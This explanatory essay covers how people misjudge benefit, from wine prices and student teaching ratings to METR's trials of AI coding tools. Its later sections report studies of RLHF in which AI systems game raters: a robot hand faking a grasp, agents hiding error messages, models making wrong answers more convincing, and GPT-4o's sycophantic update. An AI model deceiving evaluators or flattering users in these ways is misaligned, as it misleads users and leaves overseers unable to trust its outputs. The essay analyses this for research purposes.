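### Wine that tastes better at a higher price

In the cases so far, the seller's presentation changed people's estimate of the outcome but not the outcome itself. A price label can also change the experience. In *Marketing Actions Can Modulate Neural Representations of Experienced Pleasantness*, Hilke Plassmann and colleagues (2008) gave 20 people small amounts of wine while scanning their brains. The participants believed that they were tasting five wines at five prices, but there were only three wines. One that cost $5 a bottle was also presented at $45, and one that cost $90 was also presented at $10.

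Participants in one study rated the same wine as more pleasant when they thought it cost more. The higher price also increased activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, where activity tends to rise with reported pleasure, but not in the brain areas that first process taste. When the participants tasted the wines again eight weeks later without prices, they no longer rated identical wines differently.

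People may have given the higher ratings only to look as if they recognised an expensive wine. The brain scans make this less likely but don't rule it out, because the same part of the brain also responds to other kinds of reward and to expectations. A 2017 study of 30 people by Liane Schmidt and colleagues found the same effect on ratings using one wine at three prices. In a larger experiment at a public event, Christoph Werner and colleagues (2021) found that people rated a cheap wine as more pleasant when its stated price was raised, but lowering the stated price of an expensive wine made no difference. So a high price seems to raise ratings fairly reliably, but the effect of a low price is less certain.

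Suppose a woman pays $90 for a $5 wine in a bottle with a false label and enjoys it as much as she expected. Her estimate of how pleasant it would be was correct, but only because she believed the label. She saw the label when she made the estimate, and it also helped cause the pleasure. Whether she was mistaken about the wine's value depends on which theory of well-being is true.

A hedonist should say that the buyer was right about the evening, because the pleasure was real and counts in full whatever caused it. She may still have made a bad purchase, because the other $85 could have bought something else she would have enjoyed. If a friend had secretly put the false label on a $5 bottle and given it to her, a hedonist would have to call this a favour, as long as she never found out and the trick had no other bad effects.

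On a desire theory, the answer depends on what she wanted. If she only wanted a drink she would enjoy, she got it, but if she wanted to taste a wine that experts admire, she didn't get that. In the second case she overestimated the value of the bottle, even if she never learns the truth. Theories that count only informed preferences face a further difficulty, because full information would probably spoil the extra pleasure. If she knew the truth, she would refuse to pay $90 for the bottle, but she might still think it best to leave the label on for a version of herself who did not know and had already paid.

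On an objective list theory, her pleasure can be good even if she lacks other goods. If the list includes knowledge or the appreciation of excellent things, she has less of that good than she thinks, because she is admiring qualities the wine does not have. How much this matters depends on how much weight the theory gives such goods. It probably matters very little for one bottle of wine, but a person who spent years building a collection of fakes would have lost much more.

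The theories disagree less about a buyer who pays $90 because she thinks she would prefer the wine in a blind tasting. That prediction can be tested, and for most people it would probably be wrong. In 2008, Robin Goldstein and colleagues analysed more than 6,000 blind tastings and found that people without wine training enjoyed expensive wines slightly less, on average, than cheap ones. If she serves the wine to guests from an unlabelled jug, they will get none of the pleasure that comes from knowing the price.

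## Students rating teaching and programmers rating AI tools

A wine drinker can tell how much she is enjoying a glass, even if the price on the label is part of the reason. It is harder for people to tell how much something has helped them. The benefit of a lecture or a piece of software is a difference between two outcomes:

benefit = V₁ − V₀

V₁ is how well things went with the teaching or tool a person used, and V₀ is how well they would have gone with the alternative. A student who has just heard a physics lecture can't learn the same material for the first time in a different kind of class, so she has to guess V₀. She may also misjudge V₁, because she hasn't yet had to use what she learned. Researchers can estimate the benefit for a group by randomly assigning people to the alternatives and comparing the results. In such experiments, some students and programmers believed that the less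 helpful alternative had helped them more.

### The feeling of learning

In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) compared two ways of teaching introductory physics at Harvard. They randomly assigned students to lectures by experienced, highly rated instructors or to active classes, where students spend much of the time working on problems. Both groups received the same content and handouts, and the instructor did not try to persuade anyone that either method was better. Students in the active classes learned more but felt they had learned less.

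According to The Hechinger Report, students who heard the lecture agreed more strongly in the survey that they had enjoyed it and that the instructor was effective. They also agreed more strongly with the statement "I feel like I learned a great deal from this lecture", so the lecture's higher ratings did not come only from the questions about enjoyment. Almost 150 students took part, and the researchers got the same result when they repeated the experiment the following semester.

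According to the researchers, students find a fluent lecture easy to follow and take this as a sign that they are learning. In an active class they get stuck and make mistakes, so they feel they are learning little. Deslauriers and McCarty advise teachers to tell students that this struggle is a sign of deep learning.

Part of the gap may come from unfamiliarity. The students had little experience of active classes at university, according to Boise State University's summary of the study. *College students think they learn less with an effective teaching method*, a summary from the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, adds that students can discover the value of active classes for themselves over a semester. But whole courses can show a similar gap. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in courses with a lot of group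 activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in courses with little. This was a survey, so other differences between the courses could explain the gap.

Medical students in a randomised trial, *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, instead felt that they learned more in the active sessions, whatever their earlier grades. The researchers suggest that these students may have been better at judging their own learning because they already had a degree and a year of medical school. The subject matter was also different, so the trial does not show that experience made the difference.

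### Ratings and results in later courses

Universities also ask students to rate professors at the end of a course. To check these ratings, a researcher needs students who did not choose their professors, because the best students might seek out particular ones. The researcher also needs a measure of learning that professors can't raise by marking generously.

*Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) uses data from the United States Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random in compulsory courses. Everyone who teaches a course uses the same syllabus and exams. The calculus professors split the marking by question, so the same professor marks a given question for every student. Students must then take further courses that build on calculus, even if they learned little in the first one.

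Professors tended to receive higher ratings when their students did well in calculus (rank correlation 0.36) and lower ratings when their students did well in the later courses (−0.31). The professor who ranked last for results in the later courses had the sixth-best ratings.

Carrell and West divide a professor's effect on later results into two parts:

later effect = ρ × effect on calculus results + learning that the calculus exam missed

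Here ρ is the share of a professor's effect on calculus results that carries over to later courses. Carrell and West estimated it at −0.14 and could not distinguish it from zero, so the extra marks that some professors' students earned in calculus did not seem to last. The professors see the exam in advance, and some may spend more class time on what it covers. This would fit their finding that students of less experienced professors did better in calculus and worse afterwards, but they present it only as a possible explanation. The differences between professors were also small, as having a professor one standard deviation better than average raised students' later results by only 0.05 standard deviations.

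Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2011; final version 2014), in *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, found a similar pattern at Bocconi University in Milan. They studied students who entered in 1998, whom the university had randomly assigned to a class in each compulsory course. Teachers who were one standard deviation better at improving later grades received overall ratings about half a standard deviation lower, enough to move a teacher from the middle of the ranking to the 31st percentile. As at the academy, teachers whose students did well in the exam for the teacher's own course received higher ratings.

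Braga and colleagues suggest that students rate a course by how satisfied they are with it, which depends on both what they gain and how hard they have to work. The following numbers illustrate the idea:

| | Demanding teacher | Easy teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Value of what students learn | 8 | 5 |
| Cost of the effort to an able student | 2 | 1 |
| Cost of the effort to a struggling student | 6 | 2 |
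| Able student's satisfaction | 6 | 4 |
| Struggling student's satisfaction | 2 | 3 |

Suppose two students both learn more from a demanding teacher than from an easy one, but the struggling student prefers the easy teacher. If she is reporting her satisfaction, her answer isn't a mistake, but the university would be wrong to treat it as a measure of how much she learned.

Two further results support this account. Ratings agreed more closely with later grades in classes with more students who scored high on the admission test. Students also gave lower ratings on cold and rainy days, although they filled in the forms before that day's lecture and were supposed to judge the whole course. The weather could have affected their mood, but hardly the quality of the previous months' teaching.

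### Why earlier research favoured ratings

For decades, research seemed more favorable to student ratings. In 1981, Peter Cohen pooled studies of courses in which several instructors taught parallel sections, and found a correlation of 0.43 between a section's average rating of its instructor and its exam results. Many later reviews cited this as proof that students learn more from highly rated teachers.

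Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, argue that small studies produced much of this correlation. In a course with five sections, a correlation must be about 0.88 to be statistically significant, whereas with 30 sections 0.36 is enough. If journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will mostly report very high correlations. Some have reported correlations above 0.90. When Uttl and colleagues corrected Cohen's data for this bias, the correlation fell to 0.27. They also reanalysed a 2009 collection of studies and found a correlation of −0.02 among those with at least 30 sections. Their own meta-analysis of all the studies they could find showed no significant relationship between ratings and learning.

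This differs somewhat from the findings at the academy and at Bocconi, where ratings rose with students' results in the same course. Most of the studies that Uttl and colleagues pooled did not assign students at random, which could explain part of the difference. None of this evidence suggests that high ratings are a good sign of lasting learning.

### When ratings decide careers

Nearly all colleges and universities in North America use student ratings to evaluate teaching, according to Uttl and colleagues, and the results can affect hiring, dismissal, pay and promotion. A university that promotes professors based on ratings may choose the wrong people. Ratings may also change how professors teach, as can happen with any measure that becomes a target. A professor who wants promotion could set less work, make lectures more entertaining or give higher grades.

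Lenient grading seems to improve ratings. Braga and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Anthony Krautmann and William Sander, which found that teachers who gave higher grades received better ratings even after allowing for how much students had learned. Several later studies found the same, and many researchers consider this a major cause of grade inflation. These results show that professors can gain from grading generously, but not how many do so for that reason. Leniency can't explain the calculus results at the academy, where professors marked the exams together. At Bocconi, teachers marked their own students' exams, but students rated the teachers before the exam, so lenient marking could improve a teacher's ratings only if students expected it.

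Uttl and colleagues list the main arguments made by defenders of ratings: they are cheap, they show the public that a university takes teaching seriously, they give students a say, and students are the only people who see a whole course. The last argument is a good one for facts that students can observe directly, such as whether the lecturer turned up and returned work on time. Carrell and West cite a 2009 study by Florian Hoffmann and Philip Oreopoulos, which found that professors' ratings help to predict whether students drop a course and whether they take more courses in the subject. Making students want to continue is valuable, and a comparison of exam results could miss it.

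Few people object to professors using ratings to improve their own teaching. ICE Blog's *#KeyLIMEpodcast 125*, which discusses the meta-analysis, suggests keeping the forms but calling the result "learner satisfaction". That name would be more accurate, but it would do little to protect a demanding teacher if a promotion committee had no other evidence of how well she teaches.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

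Whether an AI tool speeds up programmers' work is a simpler question, since time is easier to measure than learning. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years.

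The developers first listed the tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each task. Fixing the list in advance prevented AI from improving the results merely by producing more code or splitting the work into more pieces. When allowed to use AI, developers could choose any tool or none. They mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and the language models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

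The trial measured the change in time as

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

A value of −20% means that AI saved a fifth of the time. Tasks done with AI took 34% longer on average, but by chance they were also slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts. After the researchers adjusted for this, the estimated slowdown was 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

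| | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

Even if the true slowdown was only 2%, the developers' estimate was far off. The trial also provides some evidence about where they went wrong. They seem to have logged their time on each task fairly accurately, since screen recordings gave a similar slowdown. Suppose a task would take 100 minutes without AI, and a developer spends 119 minutes on it with AI. If she remembers the 119 minutes and still thinks AI saved 20%, she must believe the task would have taken 119 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 149 minutes without it, so her mistake is about V₀, the outcome she did not see.

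The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times on tasks with AI and 0.59 on tasks without it. But each developer completed only about 15 tasks of varying difficulty, so a 19% difference between the two kinds of task would have been hard to notice, even if they had compared their own records.

Screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing instructions for the AI, waiting for answers and checking them. They were also idle slightly more often. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and all of them said they had to modify the code it wrote. Becker and colleagues think the size of the projects and how well the developers knew them also contributed to the slowdown. The AI often lacked knowledge that the developers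 had built up over years and never written down.

The trial covered only 16 developers, fewer than half of whom had used Cursor before. They knew which tasks they were doing with AI, and several said they sometimes used it too much because they were in an experiment. With AI, they wrote 47% more code relative to the expected length of the task, so some may have done more on each task, although this difference could be due to chance. Becker and colleagues warn that AI may well have saved time for other developers, especially on new projects or in unfamiliar code.

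### The follow-up experiment

METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025. It recruited 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that it could not get a reliable estimate from the data, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

Some developers declined to take part, and METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably led more of them to decline. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI, and AI cuts three of them to 2 hours each and makes no difference to the rest. AI then reduces the total from 100 hours to 76, a saving of 24%. If she holds back two of the three tasks that AI speeds up, the total for the remaining eight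 falls from 80 hours to 72, and the experiment will show a saving of only 10%.

Measuring time had also become harder, because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running. The tasks took the original developers 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, criticises posts that present the 18% as a proven gain. That figure comes from only ten people, and its confidence interval includes a slowdown. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates a 20% speed-up after adjusting for missing tasks and developers, but it deliberately uses assumptions that favour a high figure.

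METR thinks that developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than they had been a year before, and that the experiment probably underestimates the gain. The 19% slowdown therefore shouldn't be assumed to apply to newer tools. The finding that developers misjudged the effect of AI still holds for the people and tools in the first trial. In its update, METR doesn't compare developers' estimates with their measured times, so the update can't show whether they have become better judges. Developers who now say that AI saves them time may be right but still misjudge how much. METR warns that the very high speed-ups some report may be unreliable.

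Developers' reluctance to work without AI shows that they value it, but is weaker evidence that AI saves them time. After the first trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, even though AI had slowed them down on average.

### Ease mistaken for benefit

Students and programmers may both judge how much something helped them partly by how easy it made the work feel. This can mislead students because some of the effort that a good lecture spares them would have helped them learn. Programmers may find correcting an AI's code less tiring than writing their own and conclude that it is also faster. In the earlier formula for the estimate, the ease of the work is part of s, and the mistake is in b, the belief that easier work must be more productive.

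The evidence for this is better for students than for programmers. In the physics experiment, the lecture was easier to follow and students wrongly thought it had taught them more. But it was also more enjoyable and more familiar, and the experiment can't separate these influences. The results from Bocconi suggest that effort lowers ratings, especially among weaker students, though students there rated the teacher rather than their own learning. The medical students did active work in class and still felt that they were learning more.

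For programmers, the explanation is mostly conjecture. Becker and colleagues considered whether developers were accepting slower work because it was easier, and found mixed evidence. One developer said tasks with AI "felt like less effort", while another noticed no difference. A developer in the follow-up compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Someone might reasonably prefer an easier task that takes a little longer, so lower effort could explain why developers kept using AI without explaining why they thought it was faster.

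The programmers may have kept their original opinion. Their average estimate of the time saved was 24% before the trial and 20% after it, so their experience seems to have changed their minds very little. The experts made an even larger error without doing any of the tasks, so the ease of the work can't have caused theirs. Duration neglect is not an obvious explanation either, because the students in the cold-water experiment generally knew which trial had been longer.

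In a future trial, researchers could test whether developers mistake ease for speed by asking them, after each task with AI, how hard it felt and how long it would have taken without AI. METR already asks developers to forecast the time without AI before they start a task. If the explanation is right, developers should raise that estimate most after the tasks that felt easiest. A similar test could show whether people overrate AI advice because it is easy to read.

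## AI answers judged by people who see too little

The programmers in METR's trial were judging finished tools. AI developers also use people's judgments to train systems, so mistakes in those judgments can affect how a system behaves. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early example. Researchers were training a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, and people watched short clips of its movements and chose the better ones. The hand learned to move between the camera and the ball without grasping it. From the camera's angle this looked like grasping, so people rewarded it.

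Once the researchers noticed the problem, they solved it by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. Someone with a few minutes to judge a long argument or a complicated program may miss just as much, and there may be no obvious sign of the mistake.

### How the training works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system to produce outputs that people rate highly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe a method that repeats four steps:

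1. The system produces outputs. For a robot these are movements, and for a chatbot they are answers.
2. People compare two outputs at a time and choose the better one.
3. A second AI model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each output a score.
4. Further training changes the system's behaviour so that its outputs earn higher scores from the reward model.

If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, the predicted probability that a person will choose A is

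e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a score one point higher gives 73%. In the third step, the scores change until these predictions fit people's choices as well as possible.

The reward model is needed because training takes far more trials than people could judge. Teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip took about 900 human judgments and less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot practised for about 70 hours of simulated time. The method also lets people teach things they can recognise but not easily define. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing their own formula to reward a backflip, and the backflip it produced was less elegant.

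The reward model can fail to predict what people would choose. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new comparisons throughout training helps prevent a system from exploiting such failures. They also allowed for a 10% chance that a person answers at random. Neither measure would have corrected the robot hand, because the people watching it actually preferred those clips and all made the same mistake.

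### When training pursues overestimates

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what RLHF does when raters see only part of what happened. They assume that a rater forms beliefs about the rest and judges by the value she expects:

estimate = Σ B(h | o) × V(h)

Here, o is what the rater sees, h is a full history that might have happened, V(h) is the actual value of h, and B(h | o) is how likely she thinks h is, given o. This is the earlier formula for an estimate, written as a sum. Standard RLHF treats her choices as if she had seen everything, so the system learns to maximise the average estimate instead of the average actual value.

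One of their examples is an AI agent that installs software on a user's computer. The rater sees only a log of messages, and the agent can suppress error messages. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a working installation is worth 10 to the user. A failed one with an error message is worth −2, and a failed one without a message is worth −4, because the user doesn't know that anything needs repair. The rater sees a log that doesn't mention the software at all. She thinks there is a 90% chance that the agent never tried to install it, which would be worth 0, and a 10% chance that it failed and hid the error. Her estimate is

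0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4

If the agent did hide a failure, she has overestimated the outcome by 3.6 points. She correctly gives −2 to a failure with an error message, so she prefers the hidden failure to the visible one. Now suppose that the installation succeeds half the time, and that a success looks the same in the log either way:

| What the agent does | Average actual value | Average estimate |
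|---|---|---|
| Leaves error messages visible | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Hides error messages | 3.0 | 4.8 |

Training on her ratings would favour hiding the errors, although this makes the user worse off.

With these numbers, the agent benefits from hiding errors as long as the rater thinks an empty log has less than a 50% chance of concealing a failure. Lang and colleagues tested a similar example in a simulation, and the agent's behaviour changed exactly where their theory predicted. The problem would disappear if the rater knew precisely how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly. She would then know that this agent always tries the installation, so an empty log must mean a hidden failure. Real raters can't know this much, particularly while training keeps changing the agent's behaviour.

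Lang and colleagues call a system's behaviour deceptive inflation when it leads raters to overestimate more, and earns higher estimates, than the behaviour that is actually best. The definition doesn't require any intention to deceive. Scott Emmons, one of the researchers, explains in an interview (Filan's *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*) that trial and error is enough to produce it. He compares it to sweeping dirt under the couch when his parents had asked him to clean the house.

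Raters who are too suspicious cause a different problem, which the researchers call overjustification. Emmons's example is a child who carries his broom through the living room on every trip so that his parents will see him working. They know he is cleaning, but the job takes longer and he keeps interrupting their television. Similarly, if a rater doubts that an empty log means success, an agent can earn higher ratings by producing a long log that the user doesn't want to read.

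According to the main theorem, if the same events always look the same to the raters, a system that maximizes their estimates of value but not actual value must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem doesn't establish how large the harm will be or how often it occurs in practice.

Developers could try to correct for what raters can't see by taking the raters' beliefs into account. Lang and colleagues did this with simulated raters whose beliefs they knew exactly, and the system learned the best behaviour in three of four cases where standard RLHF had failed. They attribute one of these successes to luck. The fourth case failed because even perfect knowledge of a rater's beliefs may not reveal how much she values each outcome. If two outcomes always look identical to her, her ratings reveal only the average of the values she places on them, so a person who wanted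 errors hidden could give the same ratings as one who did not.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes real language models' mistakes harder for people to detect. They used two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five hired evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to read the argument, consult the passage and decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests.

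The evaluators judged outputs from each model before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's ratings of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. They chose this because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

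| | Questions, ratings of similar arguments | Questions, general preferences | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more outputs after the training, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. The false positive rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accept as right, also rose. Wen and colleagues calculated it only for questions and problems that a model got wrong both before and after the training, so the rise doesn't come from a change in which ones the models failed. In the first condition, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

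Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the condition, made more errors after the model's training, so a few gullible people did not cause the result. Wen and colleagues concluded from the evaluators' comments that the model's wrong arguments had become more consistent and their invented or selectively quoted evidence more believable. Its wrong programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first. Some passed every test an evaluator wrote but failed most of the tests in the dataset.

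The researchers also ran a control in which they rewarded the models only for correct answers and for programs that passed all the tests. Correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than further training alone, caused most of the effect.

The study used small models, with about seven billion parameters, and gave evaluators short time limits. Evaluators with more time or expertise might have done better. Those in the study also judged each output as a whole, and Wen and colleagues note that evaluators who give more detailed feedback might be harder to mislead.

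### Whether ordinary training has this effect

A more serious objection is that the training itself may have gone wrong. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) reviewed the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They acknowledge that this evidence is only partial, because they did not correct and repeat everything, but they consider the bugs alone serious enough to threaten the conclusions.

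Wen and colleagues' description shows some of the weaknesses. They based the reward for programs on two easy tests rather than people's ratings, so it is unsurprising that the model learned to pass easy tests. For the questions, their summary of the training data lists the question and the possible answers as inputs, but not the passage. If the model did not have the passage during training, it had little chance of learning to find the right answer, and arguing more persuasively was one of the few ways left to earn a higher reward.

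The evaluators' mistakes are still evidence about people. The evaluators saw the passage, had an incentive to be right, and accepted far more wrong answers from one version of the model than from the other. It remains unclear whether the RLHF that companies use produces models like this.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some evidence that RLHF can make a model's responses more misleading. After RLHF, more than 80% of the model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. On a benchmark called Marketplace, the responses also contained more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering, which is the use of true statements to mislead. These measures don't show how many readers would come to believe something false. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes sycophancy as another well-known side effect.

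### Whether ratings express preferences at all

In these experiments, evaluators had an opinion about each output but lacked the information or time to get it right. A rater may also have no settled opinion. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested this with a method from research on choice blindness, people's failure to notice that someone has swapped what they chose for something else. In the original experiments, people looked at photos of two faces and chose the more attractive one, and most didn't notice when the researchers then handed them the other photo.

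Wu asked 50 people to compare pairs of AI answers, 20 pairs each. After some of the choices, Wu showed participants only the answer they had selected and asked why they chose it. Four times per person, Wu showed the rejected answer instead. In 91% of these 200 cases, the participant did not report the swap. One participant had chosen an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. When shown the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

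The 91% figure probably makes people look more confused than they were. In 34.5% of cases, their reasons fitted the answer they had originally chosen, so they seem to have remembered it without noticing or mentioning the swap. In another 35.5%, the reasons were too vague to fit either answer, and they clearly referred to the substituted answer in only 21%. The swaps also came after the choices, so they don't show that the choices were arbitrary. Asking people to make the same comparisons again would test this more directly.

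In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) borrow the term "non-attitude" from research on opinion surveys, where people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. In an existing dataset of ratings of AI conversations, they found 683 pairs in which the same person had rated identical or nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of the pairs, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

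A rating of such a reply seems to reveal nothing about anyone's values. Some other inconsistencies were easier to understand. One person rated a neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. She may have considered it balanced the first time and evasive the second. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a constructed preference, one that a person forms from whatever seems important at that moment. They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another.

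In a second dataset, people rated how harmful various requests to an AI would be. When two requests meant the same but used different words, 16.7% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version. Inconsistent raters also judged requests less harmful on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters raised the average harm rating and reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests.

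The lower average ratings suggest that inconsistency introduces bias as well as random error, but they don't show whose ratings are right. Someone who scores nearly every request close to 100 will look very consistent, because her scores have little room to differ. Removing inconsistent raters could therefore favour people who consider nearly everything harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

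Wu also tested how unreliable ratings affect a reward model by reversing some of the human choices in a set of about 160,000 comparisons before training. The reward model's accuracy on new comparisons fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the choices reversed, and by 4.5 points with 30% reversed. However, reversing about 16% of the choices halved the average difference between a small reward model's scores for preferred and rejected answers, and reversing about 33% did the same for a larger model.

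A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose 73% of people prefer answer A to answer B, which corresponds to a difference of one point in their scores. If 10% of all choices are reversed at random, the share recorded for A becomes

0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1 = 0.684

A still wins, so a reward model trained on these choices would rank the answers correctly, but the difference in their scores falls to 0.77. A developer who checks only how often the reward model picks the preferred answer could miss this drop. Reversing the 30% of comparisons with the closest scores did much more damage than reversing the clearest 30%. This is worrying because people are also most likely to be unsure about close comparisons.

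### More time, AI critics and AI judges

Wen and colleagues did not test how much giving raters more time would help. The people judging programs spent slightly longer on those written after RLHF (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but they made more mistakes. The people answering questions used their full three minutes in both cases. People can answer these questions well with enough time, since the dataset's correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. But such judgments are too expensive to collect for every output in training.

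Raters can also get help from other AI systems, which might criticise an answer or argue opposite sides of a question. Early experiments had mixed results. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text, while Akbir Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers. The same year, Nat McAleese and colleagues found that AI critics helped catch bugs in code written by AI. Wen and colleagues pointed out that most research on such aids had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors, the kind raters most need help with.

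Wen and colleagues tested a tool that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at detecting flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it was little better than guessing on the programs that misled the student evaluators.

Developers can also replace human raters with AI judges, but these can be unreliable in other ways. Wu had fifteen language models choose between pairs of answers, then told each model that it had chosen the other one. Nine of them almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six accepted the false claim in 4% to 33% of cases. The models often needed their earlier reasoning to catch the mistake. When Wu asked for a choice without reasons, the share of false claims that DeepSeek-R1 accepted rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

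Wu also correctly told each model which answer it had chosen, then said the other was much better and asked it to reconsider. Among the thirteen models with usable results, the median model changed its choice 91.4% of the time. An AI judge that no one argues with would not face this pressure, but a developer who discusses verdicts with the judge could easily lead it to repeat the developer's own opinion.

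## AI advice rated by the people who receive it

Chatbot users also rate answers, often by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Unlike the hired evaluators who judged AI arguments and programs, they may have a personal interest in the answers, and they usually rate advice before acting on it. Suppose a woman quarrels with her sister and asks a chatbot whether she should apologise. It replies that she was right and that her sister owes her an apology. She feels much better and clicks the thumbs-up. The value of the advice depends partly on whether the sisters are still speaking a year later, which nobody knows when she clicks.

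A user who rates a chatbot's advice about her own quarrel knows far more about the quarrel than a hired rater would, but she may also want to hear that she was right. If developers train a chatbot on ratings like hers, it may become sycophantic, tending to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company had recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April, when it changed the model's instructions that night, and it began restoring the previous version the next day.

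OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a candid answer gets 8 points on the main signal and 5 on users' clicks, while a flattering answer gets 6 and 9. If clicks make up 10% of the total, the candid answer scores higher, by 7.7 to 6.3. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8. The order changes once clicks count for more than a third of the total, even though nobody has decided to reward flattery.

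Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But OpenAI judged that trial by clicks, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model, so the trial was likely to share any bias in the clicks used for training. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

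OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a model's release, even when user trials look good. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Users who answer later will have seen more of the consequences of the advice, but their answers are still estimates.

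The episode is good evidence that a trial based on users' approval can miss sycophancy. It is weaker evidence that the clicks were the main cause, because OpenAI published no figures on how much each change contributed and thought that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations had made sycophancy worse in some cases.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

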